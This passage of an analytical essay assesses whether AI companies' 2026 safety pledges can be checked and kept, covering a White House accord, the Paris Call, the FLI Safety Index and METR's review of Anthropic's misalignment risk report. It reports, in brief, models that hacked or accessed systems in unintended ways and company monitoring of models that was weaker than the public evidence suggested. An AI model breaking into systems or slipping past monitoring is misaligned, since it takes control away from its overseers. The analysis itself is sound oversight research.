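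*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four parts of the commitment. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signatories as adding that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", a statement that does not commit them to anything.

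Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The accord's obligation is close to zero on Abbott and Keohane's scales, so only people who notice a breach and care about it can penalize it. The signatories' other audiences, such as investors, might impose some penalty. If Anthropic told investors it had an independent auditor when it didn't, they could sue over the false statement, though not over the broken promise.

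The first clause has the most demanding wording. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* reproduces the pledge, which calls for robust controls so that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If this is a promise about results, the next break-in by a model is a breach. If it is only a promise to build controls with that aim, a company whose model broke into a system could still say that its controls were robust. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported such incidents before they signed, so they had reason to prefer the second reading. Under either reading, a scorer could count the incidents if they became public. In October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the federal task force that oversees the accord told companies to report them.

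The original text had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. They make several of the clauses much easier to score:

| Pledge | Due | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company names a team, which may be one it already had |
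| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if either side publishes it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Everything, since the promise is to announce |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
| "Aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether a meeting took place, if the company discloses it, but a missed meeting would not prove a breach |

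The dates let readers check whether the companies set up the machinery, but the accord leaves open whether it has to work. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December and receive no report for years, because nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The White House also hasn't announced any duty to publish the auditor's findings. The accord is therefore partly in line with Wang and colleagues' recommendation on precision, whether or not they influenced it, but hardly at all with their recommendation on public evidence.

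### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

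The words "where appropriate" make it impossible to score any company as having breached the testing clause. A company that commissions no outside tests can say that none were appropriate, and unless the signatories name someone else to judge, its own opinion settles the matter. A researcher could still count the outside tests each company commissions, which would be useful information about conduct but would not show whether the company kept this promise.

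The clause on alerts is easier to check against conduct. If a serious incident became public and a signatory government said it had learned of it from the newspapers, that would look like a breach. But governments that receive alerts may prefer to keep them confidential, so an absence of complaints will be weak evidence of compliance.

### The AI Safety Index

A different approach is to have experts grade the companies, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, does in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied largely on public policies, research and reports, along with a survey the institute sent to the companies.

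Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The industry did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from escaping human control.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". The clearest case is Anthropic, which withdrew its promise in February. OpenAI at most weakened its promise, because its framework still included the instruction to halt at the Critical threshold when Astra approached that threshold in August.

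These four companies also took the top four places, which makes some sense because a company has to make a promise before it can retreat from one. A list of retreats is therefore a poor guide to which company is the least careful. xAI ranked near the bottom for reasons other than a withdrawn pause promise that the reviewers singled out.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the index's survey, and three of the four failed. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, but reviewers also had less evidence about these four. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. Several reviewers are prominent campaigners on the dangers of advanced AI, so an industry panel might have graded more generously. Axios reported both objections, but neither explains why Anthropic,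 the highest graded of the nine companies, received only a C+.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had taken part after showing little interest at first. If he is right, the index may be more useful as pressure to disclose than as a measurement.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Reviewers with inside access can check how accurate a public score is likely to be. METR had such access when it examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR published its findings on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

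METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would stop them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring Anthropic from its publications alone would therefore have given it too much credit for monitoring.

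Wang and colleagues worry that a company can score zero despite good conduct. METR's review shows that a company can also earn a point despite poor conduct, because it chooses which examples the public sees. These errors do not cancel out neatly, because companies that publish a lot are likely to look better than they are on the subjects they describe, while those that publish little are likely to look worse than they are on every subject.

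Readers still have to trust METR's account of the withheld examples. METR also depends on companies for access, which gives it some reason to be gentle. That makes its harsher findings more believable, for the same reason that a company's unflattering statements tell a reader more than its flattering ones. METR's conclusion that the risk was low deserves more caution, though METR itself weakened that conclusion by basing it on the limits of the models.

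### Does stronger wording predict better conduct?

All 16 companies signed essentially the same text for the 2023 commitments, but their scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent. At first sight, this suggests that wording hardly matters, since the same wording cannot explain different scores. Company size, money, an established safety staff and a habit of publishing are more likely explanations.

Some of the more precise clauses scored worst. The commitment on model weights requires companies to limit access to people "whose job function requires it" and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. By the researchers' account, only Anthropic described such a programme, whereas 12 of the 16 companies got the point for the much looser promise of "advancing AI safety research". But the scoring rules would produce this result even if precise promises worked well, because almost any research counts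 as advancing research, and companies have good reason not to describe how they detect insider threats. The difference in scores therefore reflects what is easy to prove more than what companies did.

A third comparison uses the wording scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Cohere have scores from both groups:

| | Wording of the 2025 framework | Conduct on the 2023 commitments |
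|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two orders differ only in two swapped pairs of neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean identical orders. If the orders were unrelated, a match at least this close would still occur about 7 percent of the time (8 of the 120 possible orders). The comparison covers only five companies, and adding others that both groups scored, such as Amazon, could change the result. More importantly, both groups worked from company documents, so a company with a large policy staff would score well on both measures even if its conduct were ordinary.

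A convincing test needs a measure of conduct independent of the company's own prose, and climate policy has one in carbon emissions. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), Julia Bingler and colleagues applied their program for classifying climate commitments to 14,584 annual reports. The reports covered 2010 to 2020 and came from companies in the MSCI World index, which tracks large firms in developed countries. They measured each company's cheap talk as the share of its climate commitments that were vague. Writing "we are committed to reducing our footprint" would raise that share, and giving a target and a year would lower it.

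Companies with more cheap talk had faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. Of the outside pressures studied, only targeted engagement, in which investors press particular companies on climate, was associated with less cheap talk. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that signing a general pledge makes a company more precise.

The finding supports treating vague wording as a warning sign, with several qualifications. A company planning to build new factories has reason both to expect higher emissions and to avoid a specific target. Its vague wording is then a sign of the plan rather than a cause of the emissions, and a law requiring every company to write precisely might remove the warning without changing the plans. A pattern across thousands of reports is also weak evidence about any one company. The program makes mistakes too, although random mistakes would usually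 make a real pattern look weaker.

Climate pledges can be checked against tonnes of carbon emitted, but AI safety has no equivalent measure. Counts of incidents come closest, but a company that monitors its models well will find more incidents, so a careful company could have a worse record than a careless one. Findings by embedded evaluators would be a better measure if several companies admitted the same evaluators on the same terms and let them publish.

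The White House deadlines will soon allow a small test of whether firmer wording produces better conduct. The same six companies committed to hire an auditor by the end of December but only to "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. If all six hire auditors and only three committees meet, the result will be consistent with firmer wording having an effect. But hiring an auditor may simply be easier than arranging a meeting of independent directors, and outsiders would not know if a committee had met without disclosing it.
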